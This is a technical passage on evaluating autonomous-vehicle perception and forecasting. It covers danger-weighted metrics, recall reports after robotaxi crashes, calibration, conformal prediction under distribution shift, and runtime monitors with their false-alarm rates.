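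### Weighting errors by their danger

Researchers have proposed several ways of giving dangerous errors more weight. The simplest uses distance. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, modify intersection over union so that the near side of an object counts for more. The weight of each point is

(distance from the car to the object's centre / distance from the car to the point)^α

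where a larger α puts more emphasis on the near side. With α = 2, the rear end of the lorry has a weight of 2.25 and its front end 0.56. If the calculation treats the lorry as a line along the road, the box that is too close now scores 0.84 and the one that is too far away scores 0.70.

An earlier metric by the same group checks whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. It does not penalise boxes that are too large or too close, which might make a car brake needlessly. The group's NDS-USC score therefore averages this metric with the conventional nuScenes detection score, which combines mean average precision with errors in position, size and other quantities.

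Distance alone ignores speed. Time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972, is the time until two road users meet if they continue as they are. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, convert it into a criticality between 0 and 1:

criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (time to collision − 2.5 s)))

When a car travelling at 40 km/h is 15 m from a stationary car, the time to collision is 1.35 seconds and the criticality is 0.97. At 90 m, the criticality is practically zero. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that time to collision leaves out objects that are not on a collision course. *EPSM* therefore also considers how closely two road users will pass each other, and it includes vehicles approaching from behind.

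Pedestrians can change direction at any moment, so *EPSM* gives them the maximum criticality whenever the car is within the distance they could walk in four seconds, about 5 to 6 m. The rule ignores the car's speed, and a pedestrian 15 m ahead is beyond that distance, so an assessor would need to check how an implementation rates that person.

The metric then multiplies criticality by the severity of a possible collision. For pedestrians, severity comes from a statistical model of real accidents, in which a 40-year-old hit at 50 km/h has about a 5% probability of dying and an 80-year-old 29%. The overall score counts the worst object sixteen times and the second-worst four times, so that many correct detections do not outweigh one dangerous miss.

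Engineers can also measure how an error changes the car's planned path. They run the planning software once with the detector's output and once with the true objects, then compare the paths. If the paths are the same, the error had no effect in that scene. The result is valid only for that planner, so engineers must repeat the test if the planner changes. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates how hard the car would have to brake or swerve because of an error, which doesn't require running a planner. Under one way of checking for collisions, all the established criticality metrics it examined correlated with one another at more than 0.69, where 1 means an identical ranking. The new braking metric correlated with them at no more than 0.41. A manufacturer may therefore provide little more information by reporting three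 established metrics than by reporting one. The new metric's low correlation shows that it measures something different, but not that it predicts crashes better.

### Tests of whether the metrics track safe driving

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested *EPSM* on 159 simulated scenarios in which the car collides with another vehicle. In one, the detector misses a car approaching from the left at an intersection. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout, while the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames. Across all scenarios, the F1 score averaged 0.97 and the object safety score 0.70. The detections came from a statistical sensor model instead of a real network. The test shows that the metric reacts to the situations it was designed for, but the researchers did not examine whether cars with lower-scoring detectors crash more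 often.

The evidence for NDS-USC is more direct. The group compared the scores of detectors with the collision rates of simulated cars that used them.

| Metric | Correlation with the simulated collision rate |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.806 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

Squaring these figures shows that, in a linear model, mean average precision accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates and NDS-USC for 86%. The comparison comes from an earlier simulator study by the designers of NDS-USC, so independent replication would strengthen the evidence considerably.

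In 2026 Liao and colleagues also used their near-side weighting to train SparseDrive, a network that turns sensor data into a planned path. On recorded drives, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. Over the same runs, the nuScenes detection score fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, and the average displacement error of the forecasts rose from 0.62 to 0.63 m. A developer who looked only at these two figures would have chosen the version whose planned paths led to more collisions. Because the other road users in a recording cannot react to the car, the collision rates are not estimates of crashes on the road.

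Their tests with roadside sensors show a similar discrepancy. Adding roadside lidar to a car's own lidar raised mean average precision from 57.0% to 67.5% for objects visible from the car. With the near-side weighting, the score rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%. The extra sensors helped the network find more objects but tended to shift the boxes slightly away from the car.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined displacement error for the car's own planned path. An open-loop test compares one planned path with a recording. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated car, other road users react, and small errors can build up. The team at Bosch collected published results for systems tested both ways.

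Across seven systems, the rank correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since lower error should go with better driving, but with so few systems the result is indistinguishable from no relationship. UniAD had the smallest displacement error, 0.73 m, but the second-worst driving score. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 m and the best score.

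A combined open-loop score that includes collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight systems. On their own, its safety components had lower correlations, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions, while progress along the route reached 0.83. The correlation for avoiding collisions may be low partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, which leaves little variation.

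The driving score is also a questionable measure of safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. Under the rules that applied to the seven systems, each instance of driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.70. A car that is too slow twice therefore scores 0.49, slightly worse than one that hits a pedestrian. The combined score's high correlation shows that it predicts good results in this simulator, which depend partly on reaching the destination on time.

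On this evidence, metrics that weight errors by danger correlate with simulated collisions better than mean average precision does, and displacement error is a poor guide to how well a car drives. None of these studies compared a metric with crashes on public roads.

### Runs of errors

All the metrics so far can be averages over single images, so a detector that misses many people in a few images can score the same as one that misses a few people in every image.

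If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in each image and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses a pedestrian in five images in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Independence means that a miss in one image doesn't change the probability of a miss in the next. Misses are not independent when the detector cannot recognise a certain kind of pedestrian. If it never detects 1% of pedestrians, it will miss at least 1% however many images the camera takes.

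The table compares three detectors with the same average miss rate of 5%.

| How the misses are distributed | Five misses in a row | Ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every pedestrian, independently | 0.00003% | 0.00000000001% |
| 50% for one pedestrian in ten, never for the others | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Always for one pedestrian in a hundred, about 4% for the others | 1% | 1% |

For five images, the worst detector in the table fails about 32,000 times as often as the calculation that assumes independent misses predicts. More images help a lot in the first two cases but not at all in the third.

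The figure of 3 in 10 million also applies only to one set of five images. In an approach that lasts 30 images, a run of five misses can begin at many points, so its probability rises to about 8 in a million even if the errors are independent.

Engineers can tell the three detectors apart only by following each pedestrian through the whole encounter and recording the longest run of misses. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a related measure, the time between an object entering the safety-critical area around the car and its first detection, and gives disproportionate weight to longer delays.

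When engineers estimate how often a detector completely misses a pedestrian, the sample size is the number of different people, not the number of images. If the detector finds every one of 300 randomly chosen pedestrians in time, engineers can be 95% confident that it completely misses fewer than about 1% of pedestrians in the population sampled. Thirty images of each person would give 9,000 images, but the sample size would still be 300. The sample may also include nobody from a rare group, so the result is weak evidence about how well the detector finds people in that group. Engineers need a separate test for unequal error rates between groups.

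A missed detection can persist. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit one of the company's stationary robotaxis on 8 May 2025 and fell to the ground right beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, but it did not touch the rider. Zoox found that at very low speeds the software could stop detecting a person lying at certain places next to the vehicle. While the person stayed in such a place, waiting for more images would not necessarily have helped. Zoox updated the software in all 270 vehicles.

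### Forecasts that led to recalls

Manufacturers in the United States report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A recall of automated driving software is normally a software update. Two of these defect reports describe collisions that followed a wrong prediction by the software.

The first involved an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a joint. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how a driverless car approached one from behind in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. The car initially detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. Then the rear section hid the front one, and the bus slowed down. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h).

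The rear section of the bus remained in view, but the software gave too much weight to a part it could no longer observe. It therefore misjudged the bus's current state, which made its forecast wrong. Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* describes the bus's behaviour as "reasonable and predictable".

Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. It updated all its vehicles two days after the crash and recalled 300 copies of the driving system. Cruise said the same situation would not cause the problem again, but it did not explain what it had changed in the forecasting. An outside assessor could not judge from the report whether the update also covers similar cases, such as a lorry that hides its own cab.

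Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the second case, which happened in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck in a central turning lane was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo robotaxi approached from behind in that lane, wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and hit it with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either collision.

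Waymo attributes the error to the turned wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle, which kept the pickup at an angle and out of line with the tow truck. The report does not state which path the software forecast. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January, and again did not publicly describe the technical change.

The situation may well be exceptionally rare, as Waymo said, but two of its cars with the same software met the same pickup and made the same mistake. Similarly, one detector can miss the same person in image after image. An estimate that treats cars in a fleet as independent will understate how often such collisions happen in groups.

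Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the closest later case, a collision between an empty robotaxi and a car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. At speeds above 40 mph (64 km/h), the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car edging out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane. If the car stopped instead, the robotaxi might already have planned its path around the wrong prediction and be unable to react in time. Zoox responded by restricting driverless operation to areas with speeds below 40 mph, and then updated the software in all 270 vehicles.

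In that case, the software predicted too much movement, whereas Cruise's software failed to account for the bus slowing. A forecast that overestimates a danger can therefore also cause a crash. Another recall, submitted by Zoox in March 2025, followed a crash in San Francisco. A test vehicle wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle riding between lanes and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit it from behind.

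Recalls in 2026 mostly concern other kinds of error:

- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter construction zones on freeways. The software either failed to recognise the zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards, so this was a wrong description of the scene or a wrong decision.
- Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers 223 test vehicles that could move into an adjacent lane without leaving enough room for the vehicle there. Avride wrote of inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence" but did not name forecasting as the cause. Its updates block a lane change when the software identifies a possible conflict.
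- In November, Waymo recalled its vehicles twice on one day. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that 4,488 robotaxis were affected, after some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred the company's cars from its freeways days earlier, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

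Recall reports are a poor basis for estimating how common forecasting errors are. Companies write them after an incident and choose how to describe the cause, and there is no public record of wrong forecasts that cause no trouble.

### What an assessor looks for

An assessor needs a separate error rate for each type of error and each range of distances. In the following invented results, two detectors each miss 500 of 10,000 pedestrians, so both have a recall of 95%.

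| Distance | Pedestrians | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 m | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 100 (10%) |
| 20 to 50 m | 3,000 | 90 (3%) | 150 (5%) |
| 50 to 100 m | 6,000 | 400 (7%) | 250 (4%) |

Detector B is better than detector A at long range but ten times worse at short range, where the car has the least time to react. It might still suit a motorway function that needs early warning and rarely has to detect people at short range. In a city, detector A is clearly better.

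The number of consecutive misses a car can tolerate depends on the situation. Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 40 km/h, takes ten images a second, and needs half a second for its software and brakes to respond. If a pedestrian in its path is visible from 40 m away, the car can miss them in 24 consecutive images and still stop in time. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 m ahead, the car can miss them in only one. A manufacturer that sets a single limit on consecutive misses should be able to explain which situation the limit is based on.

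The assessor then needs a reasoned link from the component's errors to a hazard for the whole vehicle. Burton describes two directions for this analysis. Engineers can start with a type of error and work out its consequences, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian in low sun. They can also start with a failure from a test or from the road and look for its cause. The articulated bus and the towed pickup both consisted of joined parts that did not move as the software expected. After either collision, engineers could reasonably search the test data for trams, caravans and trailers, and add any that are missing.

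Average displacement error is at most a starting point for assessing forecasts. The assessor should see how often the forecast showed a lane as clear that a road user then entered, how often it showed a road user in a lane that stayed empty, and what the car did in each case. These figures should cover at least the time the car needs to stop, which with the same braking is 1.4 seconds at 40 km/h and 3.5 seconds at 100 km/h, plus the half-second of delay.

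## Unpredictability and warnings that an output may be wrong

The error rates in a test report summarise thousands of past outputs. A moving car has to act on one output at a time, so it needs some warning when that output may be wrong. Engineers use "unpredictable" for three problems, which need different tests.

| What is hard to predict | Example | How engineers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a confidence score is right | Of 1,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, only 700 contain a real pedestrian | Compare confidence with accuracy |
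| What the network does after retraining | An update finds as many pedestrians as the old version, but not the same ones | Train several times and compare the results person by person |
| How the network responds to something unfamiliar | A lorry lies on its side across the road | Search for such scenes before release and watch for them during driving |

A trained network normally gives the same output each time it processes the same image. But training involves random choices, such as the order of the images, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks. Suppose the old and new versions of a detector each miss 5% of pedestrians, and half of the pedestrians they miss are the same. Recall stays at 95%, but the new version misses some pedestrians that the old one detected, and these make up 2.5% of all pedestrians. A test report for the old version is therefore weak evidence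 about the new one.

### Noise and missing knowledge

A single output can be uncertain because of noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the network has not learned enough (epistemic uncertainty). For example, a pedestrian 90 m away may cover so few pixels that no detector could place the box exactly. Epistemic uncertainty can arise when the training images contained no wheelchair users. More training images reduce epistemic uncertainty but not noise, which a sharper camera or a second sensor can reduce.

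The distinction affects what the car should do. If a distant pedestrian is merely blurred, slowing down and waiting for a few more images will probably resolve the doubt. If the network never learned to recognise wheelchair users, it may still miss one at 10 m.

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, used a detector that outputs a noise estimate with each box. Training favours a large estimate where the box is very inaccurate and penalises large estimates elsewhere. Earlier work they cite found that such estimates correlate with distance, poor image quality and how much of the object is hidden. The estimates are less reliable for showing what the network doesn't know, because it learned to make them from the same images as everything else.

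### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Burton lists this among the guarantees a safety contract can contain, for example that about 80% of detections made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

Calibration matters because the car has to weigh a possible miss against a possible false alarm. Suppose a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm, and a box has a probability p of containing a real object. The expected loss is λp if the car discards the box and 1 − p if it keeps it, so the car should keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ). *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) proposes this rule for detectors in bad weather. With λ = 19, the threshold is 0.05. If 10% of boxes with a confidence of 0.04 contain a real person, the car discards boxes it should keep.

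Engineers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the boxes into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct boxes:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (boxes in the bin / all boxes) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 boxes.

| Average confidence | Boxes | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
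|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 340 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 400 | 120 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

A detector's expected calibration error means little unless the report also states the lowest confidence included in the calculation. Suppose an overconfident detector has an error of 0.06 over 1,000 boxes. If it also outputs 9,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.02, of which 2% are correct, the error drops to 0.006, although the detector is just as overconfident about the boxes that the car acts on.

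A detector with a low calibration error can also miss many objects. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime images and tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night. The table shows four of the detectors.

| Detector | Calibration error, clear day | Calibration error, night | Fall in mean average precision at night |
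|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 58% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 63% |

YOLOv8n detected 45% of people by day and 25% at night, yet its calibration error was slightly lower at night. Calibration error is calculated only from the boxes that a detector outputs, so it does not account for people the detector misses.

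One confident mistake does not show that a network is badly calibrated. Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" for its collision in Las Vegas, but even a perfectly calibrated network is wrong about once in every 20 forecasts it makes with a confidence of 0.95. Engineers would need to check many forecasts with similar confidence to tell whether the network was badly calibrated.

### Temperature scaling and ensembles

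Temperature scaling corrects confidence scores after training. A detector first computes a raw score z, which can be any number, and usually converts it to a confidence score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Temperature scaling divides z by a constant T before this conversion. Engineers choose T so that the resulting confidence scores fit a set of labelled calibration data. A T above 1 moves all confidence scores towards 0.5.

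In the example with 1,000 boxes, T = 1.7 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.75 to 0.66, which almost removes the overconfidence. It also raises 0.30, which was correct, to 0.38. The expected calibration error falls from 0.06 to about 0.03. The boxes keep the same ranking by confidence, so the detector is no better at telling people from shadows. Because the confidence values change, engineers have to reset any threshold they chose earlier.

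Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested this on nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving. They measured the error at several confidence thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60 and averaged the results, so boxes with very low confidence could not dominate. They also repeated the test with artificially degraded sensor data. These are the results for a camera-based detector:

| Correction | Calibration error, ordinary data | Calibration error, degraded data |
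|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9% | 12.3% |
| One temperature per class | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| One temperature per class, adjusted for unfamiliar objects | 5.8% | 9.7% |

On degraded data, even the detector with a temperature for each class was worse calibrated than the uncorrected detector on ordinary data. The reason, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in new environments, is that temperature scaling assumes the calibration data come from the same distribution as the data the detector will run on. The adjustment in the last row compares the network's internal description of each object with those from training and changes the temperature accordingly. It improved calibration a little on degraded data but worsened it slightly on ordinary data.

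An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. If the networks disagree about an object, this suggests missing knowledge, meaning that the training data did not determine the answer. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network by running it several times with different random parts switched off. Both methods multiply the computation needed.

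In the nuScenes test, an ensemble of six networks had a calibration error of 9.1%, no better than the single uncorrected network, and mean average precision fell from 38.3% to 33.2%. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this largely to the step that merges the six sets of boxes, which often combined neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. The result is therefore weak evidence against ensembles in general, but it shows that an ensemble designed to express uncertainty can make detection worse.

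### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin to each output and guarantees how often the true value will fall within that margin. It works with any network, including one that forecasts pedestrians' movements three seconds ahead.

1. Engineers freeze the trained network and collect calibration examples that played no part in its development, say 99 pedestrians from 99 different drives.
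2. For each pedestrian, they measure the distance between the forecast position and the true one.
3. They choose α, the share of failures they will tolerate. Here it is 0.1.
4. They sort the n errors from smallest to largest and pick the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 errors, that is the 90th. Suppose it is 1.8 m.
5. During driving, the car draws a circle with a radius of 1.8 m around each forecast position and plans a path that avoids it.

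The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the next pedestrian is just like the 99 in the calibration data, the error for that pedestrian is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applied the method to motorway forecasts. On held-out data, the margins covered close to the intended 95% of true positions for both an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout.

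The argument rests on three premises:

1. *Nobody used the calibration examples to train or select the network.* Otherwise their errors are too small. Development records can confirm this.
2. *The true positions in the calibration data are correct.* Engineers can recheck a sample.
3. *The calibration examples and the road examples are exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any result. Engineers cannot confirm this for roads and seasons that the car has yet to encounter.

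If all three hold, the true position lies inside the circle with a probability of at least 1 − α. This conclusion follows with certainty, unlike the final step in Burton's safety argument. It holds even for a poor network, though the circles are larger.

The guarantee is an average, however, so a coverage of 90% could consist of 95% for adults and 45% for children if one pedestrian in ten is a child. It is also an average over all possible calibration sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) repeated the procedure 1,000 times on nuScenes, with 1,000 randomly chosen calibration examples each time. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 55% of the calibration sets gave a true coverage of at least 90%. A stricter formula reached 90% coverage in practically every repetition, but increased the radius from 24.0 to 26.8 m. The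 circles are so large partly because the forecasts extended six seconds ahead and assumed constant speed and direction.

For a detector's box, engineers need a margin on all four sides. Ries and colleagues set α to 0.1 for each side. The guarantee for the whole box is only 60% (1 − 4 × 0.1), because in the worst case no two sides fail on the same box. On three driving datasets, the padded boxes contained 72% to 75% of the true boxes. A 90% guarantee for the whole box would require an α of 0.025 per side, and so wider margins. Ries and colleagues also scaled each margin by the noise estimate, which gave clear, nearby objects tighter boxes. On the KITTI dataset, this raised the average intersection over union of the padded and true boxes from 75% to 80%, while coverage fell from 75% to 72%, still above the guaranteed 60%. None of these margins help when the detector misses an object.

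Guaranteeing a very low failure rate requires a lot of calibration data. The position in step 4 exists only if n is at least 1/α − 1. In the earlier example of a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, the car could fail in at most one in 2 million encounters. To guarantee that rate, conformal prediction would need at least 1,999,999 calibration encounters.

Repeated images of one encounter count only once, as in the earlier count of missed pedestrians. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore treats each drive as one example and takes a single planning decision from each of 300 drives in three cities. This choice is defensible, but 300 examples are far too few to guarantee at most one failure in a million.

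### When the road differs from the calibration data

The third premise no longer holds under distribution shift. If the calibration data were collected in summer and the car drives in winter, the next error is no longer equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking.

In three tests in 2026, researchers measured the effect of changing conditions after calibration. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* calibrated its margins on vehicles driving straight ahead and tested them on turning vehicles. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* calibrated a forecasting network on road users moving at less than 5 m/s and tested it on faster ones. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Lab-to-Track Thermal Transfer in EV Motorsport Powertrains* calibrated a temperature bound for an electric powertrain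 under one load profile, then changed the load and the air temperature.

| Calibration data | Test data | Target | Coverage in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles driving straight | Vehicles turning | 90% | 66.9% |
| Road users below 5 m/s | Road users at 5 m/s or more | 90% | 99.8% |
| Powertrain, first load profile | Powertrain, second load profile and a 20 °C temperature difference | 95% | 70.1% |

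The result for fast road users is less reassuring than it looks. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes* presents it as a sign of robustness and mistakenly states that exchangeable data need not have identical distributions. Two examples can swap places without changing any probability only if they have the same distribution. The theory would also have allowed coverage to fall. Margins that cover 99.8% when the target is 90% may also be needlessly large, and a car that avoids them may brake for people who will never come near it.

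The size of a shift can be hard to judge by eye. When the forecasts calibrated on nuScenes data from Boston were applied to traffic in Singapore, the 90th-percentile error barely changed, from 23.9 to 23.7 m. Switching from straight driving to turning raised it from 20.2 to 29.7 m. The forecasts assume constant speed and direction, which works about equally well in both cities but fails at any bend.

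One of the two main remedies is for engineers to enlarge the margins to reflect the largest shift they expect. For turning vehicles, this increased the radius from 20 m to between 30 and 37 m and restored average coverage to at least 90%, but only because the researchers chose a suitable allowance for the shift.

The alternative is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current conditions. For the powertrain, this recovered only 2.3 of the 25 percentage points lost. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that reweighting can work only if the calibration data include some examples of the new conditions and engineers know how much more common these conditions have become. Without such examples, the only correct margin is infinite, which at least shows that the car has no usable answer. The problem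 is harder to detect when the inputs look the same but their relationship to the truth has changed, because the method then outputs a normal margin that may be wrong.

Taylor and colleagues used a version of conformal prediction to set a detector's confidence threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on average. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Recalibrating with separate thresholds for night-time conditions brought the misses back to 20%, but the detector then output between 43 and 117 false boxes per image, more than any planning software could brake for. The car would also have to recognise the conditions to select the right threshold, and the group's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably distinguish fog from other weather.

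### Monitors during driving

A monitor checks the network's inputs or outputs while the car is driving. One type, the out-of-distribution detector, detects inputs unlike the training data. In one common method, engineers store the long list of numbers that the network uses internally to represent each training image. The detector computes such a list for the current image, measures its distance to the fifth-nearest stored list, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

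Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a network can process some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images may raise an alarm at a new style of advertising on a bus even though the detector finds the bus, and raise none when the detector misses a child half hidden by a parked car in an ordinary street. The paper recommends judging monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch.

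Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) followed that principle in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They trained a monitor to recognise images in which a detector had missed at least one person. The monitor compares the detector's internal description of an image with that of a large general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a warning. They set the monitor's false alarm rate to 5% and measured how many people the detector found in the images the monitor accepted.

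| Monitor | People found in accepted images | The same for images of rain, snow and fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | Not given here |
| Three standard out-of-distribution detectors | 65.1% to 65.5% | 67.3% to 68.3% |
| Monitor trained on missed people | 84.5% | 71.4% |

The standard detectors made almost no difference on ordinary images. The trained monitor did much better on those images, but its advantage shrank to a few percentage points in bad weather. The test used everyday photographs instead of images from cars. A monitor can also improve its score by rejecting many difficult images, so an assessor would also need to know how often the car would have to do without its camera.

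Plausibility checks use only the outputs. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, wrote one as a formal rule that anything classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead must have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images taken while it is there. They tested the rule on a detector in the driving simulator CARLA. The detector failed in 31 of 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and a monitor applying the rule caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, glare from a low sun caused the detector to miss a pedestrian in 12 consecutive images, and the monitor flagged that a tracked person had vanished without leaving the area.

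The 94% catch rate would probably be lower for dangerous errors in general, because Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the detector broke the same requirement that the monitor checks. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. A rule about objects classified as pedestrians also cannot catch a person for whom the detector outputs no box.

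Comparing the camera's output with radar can help in that case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends combining checks of the sensor data, the surroundings, the flow of data, the network's response time and its outputs, because no single out-of-distribution detector covers them all.

### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous errors that a monitor catches. If a network dangerously misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the monitor catches 90% of these misses, one dangerous miss per 100,000 pedestrians remains. Burton requires a separate coverage figure for each type of error and sets a minimum for each, because a check that removes nearly all false positives may catch no false negatives.

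An error should count as caught only if its consequences are prevented. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out 15 m ahead of a car at 40 km/h, the car can miss the person in only one image and still avoid a collision. A monitor that needs five images to raise an alarm therefore has a diagnostic coverage of zero for that situation, even if it eventually detects every such error.

### Why most alarms can be false

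According to *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a common measure of out-of-distribution detectors is the share of normal inputs they flag when set to catch 95% of abnormal ones. A score of 0% would be perfect, and about 95% would be no better than guessing. By this measure, a monitor that flags 5% of normal inputs seems very good.

Suppose one camera frame in 1,000 is bad, meaning that the network's output for it is dangerously wrong. Out of 100,000 frames, the monitor produces these results:

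| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad frames | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good frames | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are right, because good frames are so common that 5% of them far outnumber 95% of the bad ones. At ten frames a second, the car would receive an alarm about every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could flag at most 0.095% of good frames, and it would still raise a false alarm roughly every 105 seconds.

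Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged frames in a row before the car reacts. If the flags on good frames were independent, requiring five in a row would cut false alarms to about one every 90 hours. But these flags can cluster, as misses do, for example in an unfamiliar tunnel. Requiring five frames also delays the car's reaction to a real problem by half a second.

Two papers on trajectory forecasting treat the trade-off between fast detection and few false alarms as the central design question. The monitor in *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tracks the sequence of forecast errors to detect when their pattern changes. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) defines the aim as the shortest possible detection delay for a required average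 time between false alarms. Such a monitor can detect that the car has entered unfamiliar traffic, but it can measure each error only after the other road user has moved, so its warning may come too late to correct the first bad forecast.

A small test cannot show that false alarms are rare enough. Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary simulated runs, but they calculated that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% of runs, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a false alarm.

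### What the car does after an alarm

An alarm makes the car safer only if the response is safer than carrying on. Yang and Wang distinguish three kinds of response:

- In a fail-safe response, the car moves to a state of minimal risk, for example with a controlled emergency stop.
- In a fail-operational response, it switches to a backup, such as a second network or a simpler controller without AI.
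- In a fail-degraded response, it continues with reduced performance. It may slow down, leave more distance and ask the driver to take over.

The right response to an alarm depends on how often such alarms are false. Hard braking on a clear motorway can cause a rear-end collision, so an alarm that is right 2% of the time should not trigger it. The same alarm could still make the car check the radar more closely or leave slightly more distance, since neither does much harm if nothing is wrong.

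The right response also depends on the cause. A backup sensor can help if the camera has failed, and filtering may help if the image is noisy. Ferreira and colleagues warn that neither solves the problem when a familiar kind of object looks unusual, such as an overturned truck. If the object belongs to no category that the network has learned, the response should not rely on a better classification. The car could treat the object as an obstacle of unknown type and stop before reaching it.

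### Evidence on confidence scores and monitors

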